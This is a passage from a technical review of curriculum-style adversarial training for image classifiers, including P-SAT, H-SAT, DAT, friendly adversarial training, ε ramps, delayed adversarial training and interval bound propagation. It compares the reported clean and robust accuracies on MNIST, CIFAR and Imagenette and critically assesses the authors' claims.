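An example that the classifier gets confidently wrong has the same low curvature as one it gets confidently right, because the logistic loss is almost a straight line at both ends. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. P-SAT's gap avoids it by continuing to rise as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

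Computing the eigenvalue exactly for every image at every attack step would take too long, so H-SAT estimates it from how much the loss changes when the weights shift slightly along the gradient. The gradient is also approximate, because H-SAT averages it over 32 images instead of computing one for each. On three trained networks, the rank correlation between the estimated and exact eigenvalues was 0.61 to 0.65, so the estimate often puts images in the wrong order.

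The size of the estimate also varies widely between networks and datasets, so a fixed limit would need constant retuning. H-SAT therefore treats λ as a fraction. If λ is 0.3, each attack step moves only the 30% of images in the batch with the lowest estimated curvature. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. One of H-SAT's schedules is a very mild curriculum that raises λ from 0.8 to 1 by epoch 30 of 100.

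### Results on MNIST

Sitawarin and colleagues compared both methods with plain PGD training, TRADES, DAT and CAT20. They measured all the robust accuracies they reported with AutoAttack. For every method, they kept the epoch with the best robust accuracy on validation data, so early stopping did not favour any method.

On MNIST they used a small network with three convolutional layers and attacked it with 40-step PGD during training. P-SAT raised λ by a third at epochs 30, 45 and 60 of a 70-epoch run. The results, in per cent, were:

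| Training method | Clean, ε = 0.3 | Robust, ε = 0.3 | Clean, ε = 0.45 | Robust, ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 98.07 | 85.47 | 11.22 | 11.22 |
| TRADES | 98.98 | 90.70 | 97.36 | 0.00 |
| CAT20 | 99.46 | 0.00 | 99.39 | 0.00 |
| DAT | 98.93 | 92.24 | 97.98 | 65.71 |
| H-SAT | 99.01 | 80.71 | 98.35 | 54.10 |
| P-SAT | 99.16 | 92.00 | 97.87 | 58.50 |

At ε = 0.45, plain PGD training produced a constant classifier. Changing the optimiser, learning rate or random seed sometimes helped with collapses like this, but no combination made plain PGD training work at ε = 0.35 or above. Shaeiri and colleagues found nearly the same threshold with a different network, so the failure is unlikely to be specific to one setup.

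P-SAT, H-SAT and DAT all reached more than 50% robust accuracy at ε = 0.45, which is the best evidence for progressive hardening in these experiments. The same architecture could learn a robust classifier at this radius, and the AutoAttack results make it unlikely that the robustness came only from masked gradients. TRADES and CAT20 classified clean digits with more than 97% accuracy but had no robustness, so Sitawarin and colleagues weren't quite right when they said in a talk about the paper that only their methods and DAT avoided a trivial classifier.

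It is less clear which part of the method made the difference. DAT was seven percentage points more robust than P-SAT at ε = 0.45, so limiting the probability gap is neither necessary nor the best option tested. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that only curriculum-based methods succeeded, and suggest that curricula work here because they smooth the loss surface. But they also classify CAT20 as a curriculum method, and it scored zero. They attribute the masked gradients they found to its label smoothing, which replaces the fixed labels with softer ones.

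The comparison doesn't include a schedule that simply raises ε during training. Sitawarin and colleagues left out an earlier curriculum by Cai and colleagues because published results had shown that schedules of this kind do worse than DAT, and because they found signs of gradient masking in it. However, Shaeiri and colleagues made a rising-ε schedule work at ε = 0.4. Their radius, network and test attack were all different, so we can't tell whether P-SAT would beat this much simpler schedule on MNIST.

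### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

At the standard radius of 8/255, collapse is rarely a problem, and the question is whether a curriculum produces a better network. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a small residual network (PreAct ResNet-20) and a much larger one (WideResNet-34-10) for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

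| Training method | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, large | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 80.67 / 45.19 | 86.18 / 49.72 | 51.76 / 21.93 | 60.77 / 24.54 |
| TRADES | 80.50 / 45.77 | 88.08 / 45.83 | 54.73 / 20.17 | 58.27 / 23.57 |
| CAT20 | 86.46 / 21.69 | 89.61 / 34.78 | 49.29 / 13.13 | 62.84 / 16.82 |
| DAT | 81.83 / 42.97 | 86.72 / 45.38 | 54.65 / 20.85 | 54.71 / 20.35 |
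| H-SAT | 81.85 / 44.88 | 85.56 / 47.25 | 56.64 / 22.25 | 61.33 / 25.43 |
| P-SAT | 83.99 / 44.54 | 86.84 / 50.75 | 57.90 / 22.93 | 62.95 / 24.56 |

P-SAT had higher clean accuracy than plain PGD training in all four settings, by 0.7 to 6.1 percentage points. Robust accuracy changed much less, from a loss of 0.65 points to a gain of 1.03. Sitawarin and colleagues had claimed a significant improvement in both in their 2020 abstract, but in their 2021 talk they described the gains on these two datasets as "minor but consistent". The later description fits the results better, at least for clean accuracy.

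Even the small gains in robustness are uncertain, because the results include no measure of variation between seeds and a difference of one point could be due to chance. Sitawarin and colleagues also gave P-SAT some extra tuning. They found that the larger network did better when λ rose earlier, at epochs 30, 40 and 50 instead of 40, 60 and 80, and used that schedule for it. They adjusted DAT's schedule on some datasets too, but ran CAT20 only with its default settings.

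Early stopping makes it hard to tell how much of the curriculum each network completed. Robust accuracy often peaks soon after the learning rate first drops, which happened at epoch 40 in these runs. With the small network's schedule, λ did not reach 1 until epoch 80. The saved network may therefore come from a stage when P-SAT was still limiting the attack. If so, its higher clean accuracy could partly reflect weaker training attacks rather than better optimization of the same objective.

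CAT20's examples are meant to stay on the decision boundary, which corresponds to keeping P-SAT's limit, λ, at 0. On CIFAR-10, CAT20 had the highest clean accuracy and by far the lowest robust accuracy. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) similarly criticizes methods whose examples barely cross the boundary, because the resulting networks can resist PGD but not AutoAttack. CAT20's label smoothing complicates the CIFAR-10 comparison, but the result is still a good reason to keep raising λ.

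### Results at larger radii

Sitawarin and colleagues expected a curriculum to help more when the task is harder. They tested this at 16/255 and 24/255 with the small network on CIFAR-10, and with a ResNet-34 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The cells again give clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 | Imagenette, 24/255 |
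|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 63.66 / 23.78 | 41.68 / 15.21 | 49.10 / 28.00 | 42.55 / 21.05 |
| TRADES | 68.70 / 17.20 | 58.83 / 5.74 | 78.05 / 8.90 | 68.50 / 1.90 |
| DAT | 57.28 / 18.94 | 31.21 / 14.36 | 66.20 / 30.30 | 52.50 / 24.50 |
| H-SAT | 64.27 / 23.19 | 49.85 / 13.35 | 69.10 / 35.45 | 47.50 / 27.75 |
| P-SAT | 66.99 / 22.42 | 52.58 / 12.24 | 72.20 / 31.25 | 62.15 / 20.00 |

On CIFAR-10, P-SAT had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than plain PGD training at both radii. At 24/255, clean accuracy rose by 10.9 points and robust accuracy fell by 3.0 points, about a fifth of plain PGD training's robust accuracy. This trade may be worthwhile for some uses.

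The results on Imagenette are much more favourable. At 16/255, P-SAT gained 23.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.3 points of robust accuracy over plain PGD training, while H-SAT gained 20.0 and 7.5. DAT also improved on both measures. Plain training therefore probably got stuck and missed a better classifier that the same architecture could represent. The advantage is less clear at 24/255, where H-SAT was 6.7 points more robust than plain PGD training but P-SAT was one point less robust.

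The training attack may have been too weak at these radii. Sitawarin and colleagues list only one step size for CIFAR-10, 2/255. If they also used it at a radius of 24/255, ten steps could move a pixel by at most 20/255, which is less than half the width of the box. This could have lowered the robust accuracy of every method trained with the same attack.

### What adding the two accuracies hides

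Sitawarin and colleagues ranked the methods by the sum of their clean and robust accuracy. P-SAT has the highest sum in every CIFAR setting. They say that ranking by the sum is one simple option and not necessarily the best, but some of their conclusions depend on it.

The total gives clean and robust accuracy equal weight. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, TRADES has a total of 64.57, almost the same as P-SAT's 64.82 and well above the 56.89 for plain PGD training. Yet its robust accuracy is only 5.74%, which is worse than always giving the same answer. At 16/255, a network with 90% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy would beat the highest total, 89.41.

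P-SAT also has a higher total than H-SAT in nine of the ten settings, and Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that it is usually the better method. But H-SAT has the higher robust accuracy in six of the ten, including all four settings at larger radii, so someone who needs robustness at a large ε might reasonably choose it. Compared with plain PGD training, H-SAT takes about 50% more computation, while P-SAT is slightly faster because some attacks end early.

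P-SAT is at least as good as plain PGD training on both clean accuracy and robustness in four of the eight CIFAR and Imagenette settings: the large network on CIFAR-10, both networks on CIFAR-100, and Imagenette at 16/255. In the other four, it gains clean accuracy but loses some robustness. Judging whether that tradeoff is a good one would require tuning the other methods to the same clean accuracy. For TRADES, that would mean varying β, but the comparison used only β = 6 outside MNIST.

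### Smoothness and the generalisation gap

Sitawarin and colleagues also checked whether their methods smooth the loss surface as intended. On CIFAR-10, they measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the sum of all the eigenvalues and the size of the gradient at attacked images in each epoch. All three fluctuated widely until the learning rate dropped at epoch 40. After that, they were lower for P-SAT and H-SAT than for plain PGD training.

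This supports the claim that the curriculum leads to flatter minima, but not the claim that it works because they are flatter. P-SAT had lower curvature than H-SAT even though only H-SAT uses curvature to choose its examples. The measurements also hold the attacked images fixed, which Feng and Paudice noted as a limitation of other sharpness studies.

Flatter minima should also narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. Over the last 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gaps in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

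| Training method | Gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 2.42 | 2.24 to 2.60 |
| P-SAT | 2.33 | 2.09 to 2.57 |
| H-SAT | 2.08 | 1.87 to 2.29 |

The intervals for P-SAT and plain PGD training overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that P-SAT reduces the gap. The evidence for a smaller gap with H-SAT is stronger, but consecutive epochs of a run are not independent measurements, so these intervals probably understate the uncertainty. P-SAT had the lowest curvature but H-SAT had the smallest gap, so the order of the gaps does not match the order of the Hessian measurements, contrary to what Sitawarin and colleagues write. A gap of 2.4 points also leaves little to improve, which makes this small network a poor test of whether progressive hardening prevents robust overfitting.

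### Later evidence

No independent group appears to have repeated the P-SAT or H-SAT experiments. The closest test is in *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reran the curriculum by Cai and colleagues on CIFAR-10. That curriculum strengthens the attack whenever validation accuracy stops improving. Its clean accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 71.0% for plain PGD training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.6%, compared with 35.7%. P-SAT also gained clean accuracy and lost accuracy under attack in several settings, but the two curricula differ too much for this to count as a replication.

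Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary training followed by plain PGD training, with no gradual increase in difficulty. This reached 72.4% clean accuracy and 36.6% under AutoAttack. The differences are small, but they raise the possibility that much of the gain in clean accuracy at 8/255 comes from starting on clean images, and that measuring each example's difficulty adds little.

Some theory supports changing the attack gradually. Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, proved an upper bound on a network's robust error that increases with the distance between the adversarial examples of successive training iterations. In one version of the bound, later changes count for more, so the sudden late increases in P-SAT's step schedules would be a disadvantage. But an upper bound can fall without the true error falling, and this one assumes that every attack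 finds the exact worst case.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proved that models trained on hard examples generalise worse than models trained on easy ones, and that the difference grows with ε. In the 2021 preprint, they tested a method that keeps a separate radius for each image and shrinks it when the network fails on that image. With this method, robust test error rose much less late in training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* found that removing hard examples can also help, but that it is difficult to know how many to remove.

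These remedies make hard examples easier or leave them out throughout training. P-SAT protects the network from hard examples only temporarily, because every image is under full attack once λ reaches 1. If the network can fit some of those images only by memorising them, P-SAT may delay robust overfitting without preventing it. The protection would last only if training stopped before λ reached 1 or the schedule capped λ below 1.

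## Other schedules that raise attack strength during training

P-SAT judges how difficult an example is from the network's output probabilities. Researchers have tried raising several other quantities during training, mostly between 2018 and 2022:

| What rises | What sets the pace |
|---|---|
| The number of PGD steps | Accuracy on validation images |
| How close the attack comes to convergence | A fixed timetable |
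| The steps it takes to fool the network, plus a few more | The network's predictions |
| The perturbation radius ε | Usually a fixed timetable |
| No attack at first, then the full attack | A fixed epoch, or the training loss |

Many early results look less impressive now because they came from tests weaker than AutoAttack or from comparisons between networks trained under different settings.

### Raising the number of attack steps

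*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) divides training into lessons. Lesson 0 is ordinary training, and lesson k uses a PGD attack with k steps of size ε/k, starting from the clean image. After each epoch, the training program measures the share of validation images that the model classifies correctly under every attack used so far. If that share hasn't risen for ten epochs, the program restores the best weights and starts the next lesson. The last lesson used seven steps on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) and ten on SVHN (ε = 12/255).

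This curriculum did not work by itself, so Cai and colleagues added two techniques. Batch mixing fills each batch with examples from all the attacks up to the current lesson. Quantisation rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the network sees it. They counted an image as robust only if it survived PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimisation-based attack and attacks built on other networks. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-50, in per cent, was:

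| Training method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 45.39 | 19.59 |
| Plain PGD with quantisation | 46.27 | 19.59 |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 2.85 | 0.43 |
| Curriculum with quantisation | 62.78 | 62.39 |
| Batch mixing and quantisation, no curriculum | 39.90 | 72.67 |
| All three | 65.93 | 75.66 |

The curriculum alone was less robust than plain PGD training on both datasets. On SVHN, accuracy against the six-step and seven-step attacks rose to nearly 100% after lesson 7, but by lesson 9 accuracy against the six-step one had dropped below 10%. Cai and colleagues call this forgetting. It also looks a lot like epsilon overfitting, because a network that had become robust in the whole box would not fail against a slightly shorter attack. Since each attack starts at the clean image and takes steps of ε/k, each pixel can end at only a few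 distances from its original value, and these distances change from lesson to lesson. The network may have learned to resist little besides perturbations of those sizes.

Plain PGD training had the same problem with this version of the attack. One SVHN network scored 88% against the ten-step attack it had trained on and 5% against a 100-step attack.

Most of the improvement in the table appears only with quantisation, which makes it hard to trust. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced, they are 17/255 apart, so an attacker limited to 8/255 can move a pixel to at most one neighbouring level. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which is a common cause of gradient masking. Sitawarin and colleagues later found signs of masking in this method. In the AutoAttack rerun in the previous section, the curriculum was about one point less robust than plain PGD training.

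### Why the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty

More steps do not always make an attack stronger. The loss used earlier, 4(δ/ε)(1 − δ/ε), peaks at δ = ε/2. If an attack starts from the clean image and takes k steps of size ε/k in the direction of the gradient's sign, it reaches the peak with two steps, but with three it ends at ε/3, where the loss is only 8/9 of its maximum. Convergence can be measured with FOSC, which is zero when the attack has converged. Wang et al. proposed this measure, and Li and colleagues later used it to monitor TRADES.

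| Steps | Final distance | Loss | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | ε/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ε/3 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 4 | ε/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3ε/5 | 0.96 | 1.28 |

On the first image, the two-step attack reaches the peak, while the three-step and five-step attacks jump back and forth across it. On the second image, the loss rises in a straight line, and all five attacks end at the edge of the box with a FOSC of zero. A one-step attack is therefore as strong as possible on the second image but useless on the first, so fixing the number of steps in a lesson doesn't control its mix of easy and hard examples.

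Wang et al. found this mixture in practice. In the step-count curriculum on CIFAR-10, examples made with the same number of steps had widely spread FOSC values. They also found that changing the training attack's step size between ε and ε/8, with the number of steps fixed at 20, clearly affected the network's final robustness. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40, with the step size fixed at ε/6, made almost no difference.

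### Raising the attack's convergence

Dynamic adversarial training (DAT), the method that Wang et al. proposed, stops the attack on each image once FOSC falls to a limit, and lowers that limit during training:

cₜ = max(c₀ − t · c₀/T′, 0)

Here t is the epoch, c₀ is the starting limit and T′ is the epoch at which the limit reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, c₀ was 0.5 and T′ was 100 in a run of 120 epochs. The limit was therefore 0.25 at epoch 50, and PGD ran at full strength for the last 20 epochs. The schedule is fixed in advance, but the number of steps differs between images.

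The idea came from an experiment in which Wang et al. replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and PGD attacks on it converged better late in training. They concluded that strong attacks are unnecessary at the start of training and may be harmful.

They then compared DAT with plain PGD training and the step-count curriculum on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. C&W is an attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, that uses the gap between the network's outputs instead of the cross-entropy loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy against 20-step PGD and accuracy against C&W:

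| Training method | Eight-layer network | Wide residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 66.31 / 40.02 / 36.33 | 87.3 / 45.8 / 46.8 |
| Step-count curriculum | 72.40 / 40.12 / 35.77 | 77.43 / 46.06 / 42.28 |
| DAT | 72.17 / 42.40 / 37.26 | 85.03 / 48.70 / 47.27 |

DAT was the most robust in every comparison, though it beat plain training by at most one point against C&W. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the three methods were within a point of each other against 20-step PGD. DAT's advantage also shrank when Wang et al. trained on CIFAR-10 at smaller radii, down to 2/255, where the attack converges more easily.

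These gains did not hold up on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where DAT was two to four points less robust than plain PGD training in the AutoAttack tests by Sitawarin and colleagues. DAT did come first on MNIST at ε = 0.45, where plain training collapsed. It may therefore be useful when plain training stalls but of little use when plain training already works.

FOSC has its own weakness as a measure of difficulty, because it is proportional to the gradient. On the curved loss above, an attack with steps of ε/4 has a FOSC of 1.5 after one step and 0 after two. With a FOSC limit of 0.5, DAT takes both steps and reaches the peak. If the same curve were a tenth as high, FOSC would be 0.15 after the first step, and DAT would stop halfway to the peak. A barely trained network often has a nearly flat loss, so DAT probably begins close to ordinary training on noisy images.

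This also complicates one of the arguments for DAT. Wang et al. found that FOSC was lowest early in plain PGD training and took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks. The low FOSC could instead mean that the gradients were small.

Wang et al. also proved that DAT converges. Their bound on the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss has one part that shrinks as training continues and another proportional to the highest FOSC allowed. The bound therefore supports using strong attacks, which have low FOSC, at the end of training, but it gives no reason to begin with weak ones. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single peak in each box, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima.

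### Stopping soon after the network is fooled

Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, then takes τ more steps, up to a total of K. Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD. In the two-input example used for P-SAT, the prediction becomes wrong after three of five steps, so τ = 0 allows three steps, τ = 1 allows four and τ = 2 allows all five.

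With τ = 0, the rule is nearly the same as P-SAT with its limit held at 0. The attacks still become stronger during training, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. The average number of attack steps rose during training and increased slightly after each cut in the learning rate. Attack strength therefore rises as the network becomes more robust, although τ can also follow a preset schedule.

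Stopping the attack early is justified because robust accuracy counts errors, and a misclassified image is one error however high its loss. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* proves a bound on the robust error that uses the smallest loss among misclassified perturbations, plus a margin, instead of the largest loss. It also argues that pushing images far across the decision boundary mixes the classes in the network's internal representations. In one small network, the representations of fully attacked images from two classes overlapped heavily, while those from the early-stopped attack stayed mostly separate.

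Friendly training also kept working at larger radii. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested at 8/255, plain PGD training became much less robust when the training radius exceeded about 15/255. Friendly training stayed more robust there, although the version with τ = 3 began to fail above about 23/255. These results are useful evidence about stability because they cover the same network across a range of training radii, but robustness at 8/255 doesn't measure how much the network learned at the larger radius it trained on.

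At the standard radius, a wide residual network reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for plain training. The figures for plain training come from Wang et al., so the two networks had different training setups.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) retested the method under common settings, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and τ rising by one at two fixed epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%. Accuracy against PGD-10 fell by less than a point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%, so a test with PGD alone would have missed most of the loss.

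In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues tested friendly training at two radii. They also tested ATES, the predecessor of P-SAT, and the two-stage method of Shaeiri and colleagues, which trains at a smaller radius first. They used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ran GAMA, a strong variant of PGD, for 100 steps.

| Training method and radius | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
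|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 |
| ATES, 8/255 | 84.29 | 48.56 | 14.70 |
| Plain PGD, 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| Friendly, 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 |
| ATES, 16/255 | 66.78 | 47.52 | 26.50 |
| Two-stage PGD, 16/255 | 72.04 | 48.80 | 23.01 |

At the standard radius of 8/255, ATES raised clean accuracy by three points with almost no loss of accuracy under AutoAttack, the best independent result for progressive hardening at that radius. At 16/255, friendly training gained ten points of clean accuracy but lost four points of robust accuracy at its training radius. Two-stage training produced a similar tradeoff. Plain PGD training did not collapse at 16/255, so the schedules shifted the balance between clean and robust accuracy there rather than preventing a collapse.

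### Raising ε

A ramp in ε is the simplest schedule because it needs no measure of difficulty other than the radius. The ramps that Shaeiri and colleagues tried worked on MNIST but gave disappointing results on CIFAR-10. Most ramps follow a timetable, but after tracking the training loss on MNIST as ε rose, Shaeiri and colleagues also proposed stopping the ramp at the first large, sudden increase in loss.

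On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a short ramp makes almost no difference. Pang and colleagues raised ε linearly from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs of a 110-epoch run:

| Length of ramp | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 |
| 15 epochs | 82.75 | 53.27 | 48.17 |
| 20 epochs | 82.78 | 53.62 | 48.48 |

This is a fair test of whether a short ramp improves a stable run, and the ramps did not help. It provides little evidence about whether a ramp can prevent a collapse, because the run without a ramp was stable. The ramps also ended at least 80 epochs before the first learning-rate cut, which left the network plenty of time to adapt to the full attack.

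The same experiments also give reason to distrust comparisons between schedules from different papers. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could change robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is larger than most of the gains claimed for schedules at 8/255. Cai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, Wang and colleagues used 0.0001, and friendly adversarial training used 0.0002. Their learning rates and run lengths also differed.

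Longer ramps to a larger radius matter more. Addepalli and colleagues held ε at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then raised it linearly, reaching 16/255 only in the last epoch. Their full method also changes the training targets, because at 16/255 an attacked image of a frog can start to look like a deer even to a person, while plain training still uses the label "frog". They tested the schedule with both the full method and a simplified version that keeps the original targets.

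The results for a ResNet-18 are below. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy against GAMA at 8/255 and at 16/255:

| Method and schedule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full, ε held and then raised | 80.24 / 51.40 / 22.73 | 60.27 / 26.41 / 10.47 |
| Full, ε raised from the start | 80.34 / 50.77 / 22.57 | 60.51 / 26.34 / 10.37 |
| Simplified, ε held and then raised | 77.16 / 50.49 / 24.93 | 57.77 / 25.92 / 11.33 |
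| Simplified, ε fixed at 16/255 | 71.64 / 47.59 / 25.91 | 50.99 / 23.19 / 9.99 |

Holding ε steady at first had only a marginal effect. The only difference clearly larger than the variation between seeds was 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it did not appear on CIFAR-100.

The ramp itself had a larger effect. Compared with a fixed radius, it added 5.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lost one point of robustness at 16/255. Weaker training could explain both changes, since the radius averaged only about 8.5/255 over the ramp. On CIFAR-100, however, the ramp improved all three measures, including robustness at 16/255. Weaker attacks alone are unlikely to do that, so the ramp probably helped the network find a better solution. This is the strongest evidence here for raising ε in attack-based training, although it comes from one architecture and the fixed-radius runs did not collapse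 either.

Addepalli and colleagues also report that the last epoch was consistently the best for their ResNet-18, so they didn't need early stopping. The ramp may have helped prevent robust overfitting by keeping the task difficult until the end, but their method also used adversarial weight perturbation, which researchers use to reduce robust overfitting.

### Ordinary training first

The easiest start is to train only on clean images and add the attack later, which Gupta, Dube and Verma call delayed adversarial training in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. They switch to full-strength PGD either at a chosen epoch or once the training loss levels off, meaning it is within a set percentage of its average over the last few epochs.

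Gupta and colleagues began by testing a finished PGD-trained network on adversarial examples made for earlier versions of itself. The network classified the examples from early epochs almost as accurately as clean images, which led them to conclude that generating those examples had been largely a waste of time. That conclusion does not quite follow, because the early examples could still have moved the weights in a useful direction even if they no longer fool the finished network.

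The results support the method better than the argument does. These are the figures without early stopping, with PGD-10 at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 40-step PGD at 0.3 for MNIST:

| Dataset and network | Clean, plain | Clean, delayed | PGD, plain | PGD, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
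| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 44.2 | 46.6 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 44.7 | 46.7 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| MNIST, small network | 98.2 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 91.9 |

Delayed training was at least as robust in every row, and it cut the training time of the largest network from 14.7 to 7.8 hours. It improved ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 partly because it reduced robust overfitting. With early stopping, the two methods were almost equal on that network, at 40.6% and 41.1%. The study did not use AutoAttack, so the robustness figures could be somewhat too high for both methods.

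The switch must not come too late. On the WideResNet, robust accuracy was almost zero before the switch and rose very quickly afterward, as long as the switch came before the first learning rate cut at epoch 100. Switching at epoch 102 or 120 reduced both clean and robust accuracy. A network already trained on clean images probably needs large weight updates to become robust, and a low learning rate prevents them.

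If a sudden switch works about as well as a gradual increase, the details of the increase can't matter much at these radii. At larger radii, ordinary pretraining did not fix the stalled MNIST runs of Shaeiri and colleagues, but adversarial pretraining at a smaller radius did. A sudden switch is therefore enough when plain PGD training would have succeeded anyway, but intermediate attack strengths seem to be needed when it would have stalled.

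### Does a schedule prevent catastrophic overfitting or delay it?

The schedules above mostly use PGD, which rarely leads to catastrophic overfitting. In single-step training, raising ε gradually might prevent this overfitting, or only postpone it until ε reaches its target.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* gives indirect evidence that raising attack strength gradually postpones collapse. Plain FGSM collapsed when ε was above 5/255. With a random start, training collapsed once the step was longer than 8/255, whether ε was 8/255 or 16/255, so step length seems to matter more than ε. A ramp that lengthens the step along with ε would start below this limit and later cross it. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not prevent collapse.

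Pan's FGSM runs trained stably at a constant 8/255 for about 19 epochs before they collapsed, so starting at full strength is unlikely to have been the cause. Once a ramp ends, the attack is the same as in a run without one, and nothing in the schedule keeps the loss close to linear.

This doesn't prove that a ramp can only delay the failure, because the limits come from runs at a constant ε, and a network that became robust gradually might tolerate a longer step. A direct test would train two sets of networks with FGSM to the same final ε, one with a ramp and one without, and follow both for many epochs after the ramp ends. None of the studies above did this, and the closest is the step-count curriculum on SVHN. Gradually increasing the attack strength there left a ResNet-50 with no robustness, but the experiment changed the number of steps and kept ε fixed.

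More recent measurements suggest that a schedule that only raises attack strength may not suit single-step training. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the step size given by SORA's curvature estimate throughout training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SORA could use its largest allowed step fairly consistently without collapsing. On PathMNIST and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it had to readjust the step often and quickly. A fixed schedule can't respond to such changes, so on those two datasets its steps could easily be too small in one epoch and too large in the next.

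The studies of rising schedules described here all used convolutional image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to transformers or language models. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with plain FGSM, and it stayed robust on CIFAR-10 but collapsed on PathMNIST. Testing schedules on transformers would therefore require several datasets, because there might be no collapse to prevent on CIFAR-10 alone.

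## Interval bound propagation and the schedule it needs

An attack can miss the worst perturbation in the box, however gradually its strength rises. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the attack with lower and upper bounds on every unit in the network, computed for input coordinates that may each move by up to ε. Training then minimises the highest loss that these bounds allow.

Researchers had already tried training on interval bounds. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that the direct approach gave unstable results. They made training work with a different loss and a schedule that starts at ε = 0.

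### Rules for the bounds

A typical network alternates linear layers, which include convolutions, with ReLU units. IBP describes the possible values of each unit by a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, the centre is x and the radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and constant terms b changes them as follows:

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The radii add up because, in the worst case for a unit, each of its inputs moves in whichever direction does the most harm. This is also why the score of the two-input classifier in the first section fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

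ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. For example, an interval from −0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0 to 0.6.

At the output, IBP builds worst-case logits (raw class scores) by taking the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest score, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, so the input is certified. The cross-entropy loss of these logits is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and training can minimise this bound by ordinary gradient descent.

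Gowal and colleagues tightened the bound by merging the last linear layer with the comparison between classes. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, and the scores are h + 0.5 for the correct class and h for the wrong one. Bounding each score separately gives a worst-case margin of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, although the true margin is always 0.5. Subtracting the scores first cancels h and gives exactly 0.5. In their experiments, this produced a small but consistent improvement.

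IBP is also fast, because computing the bounds takes about as long as two forward passes. For a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD.

### A worked example

As an example, a network has two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂, and outputs h₁ − h₂. Its input is x = (0.6, 0.4), with ε = 0.1.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
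|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
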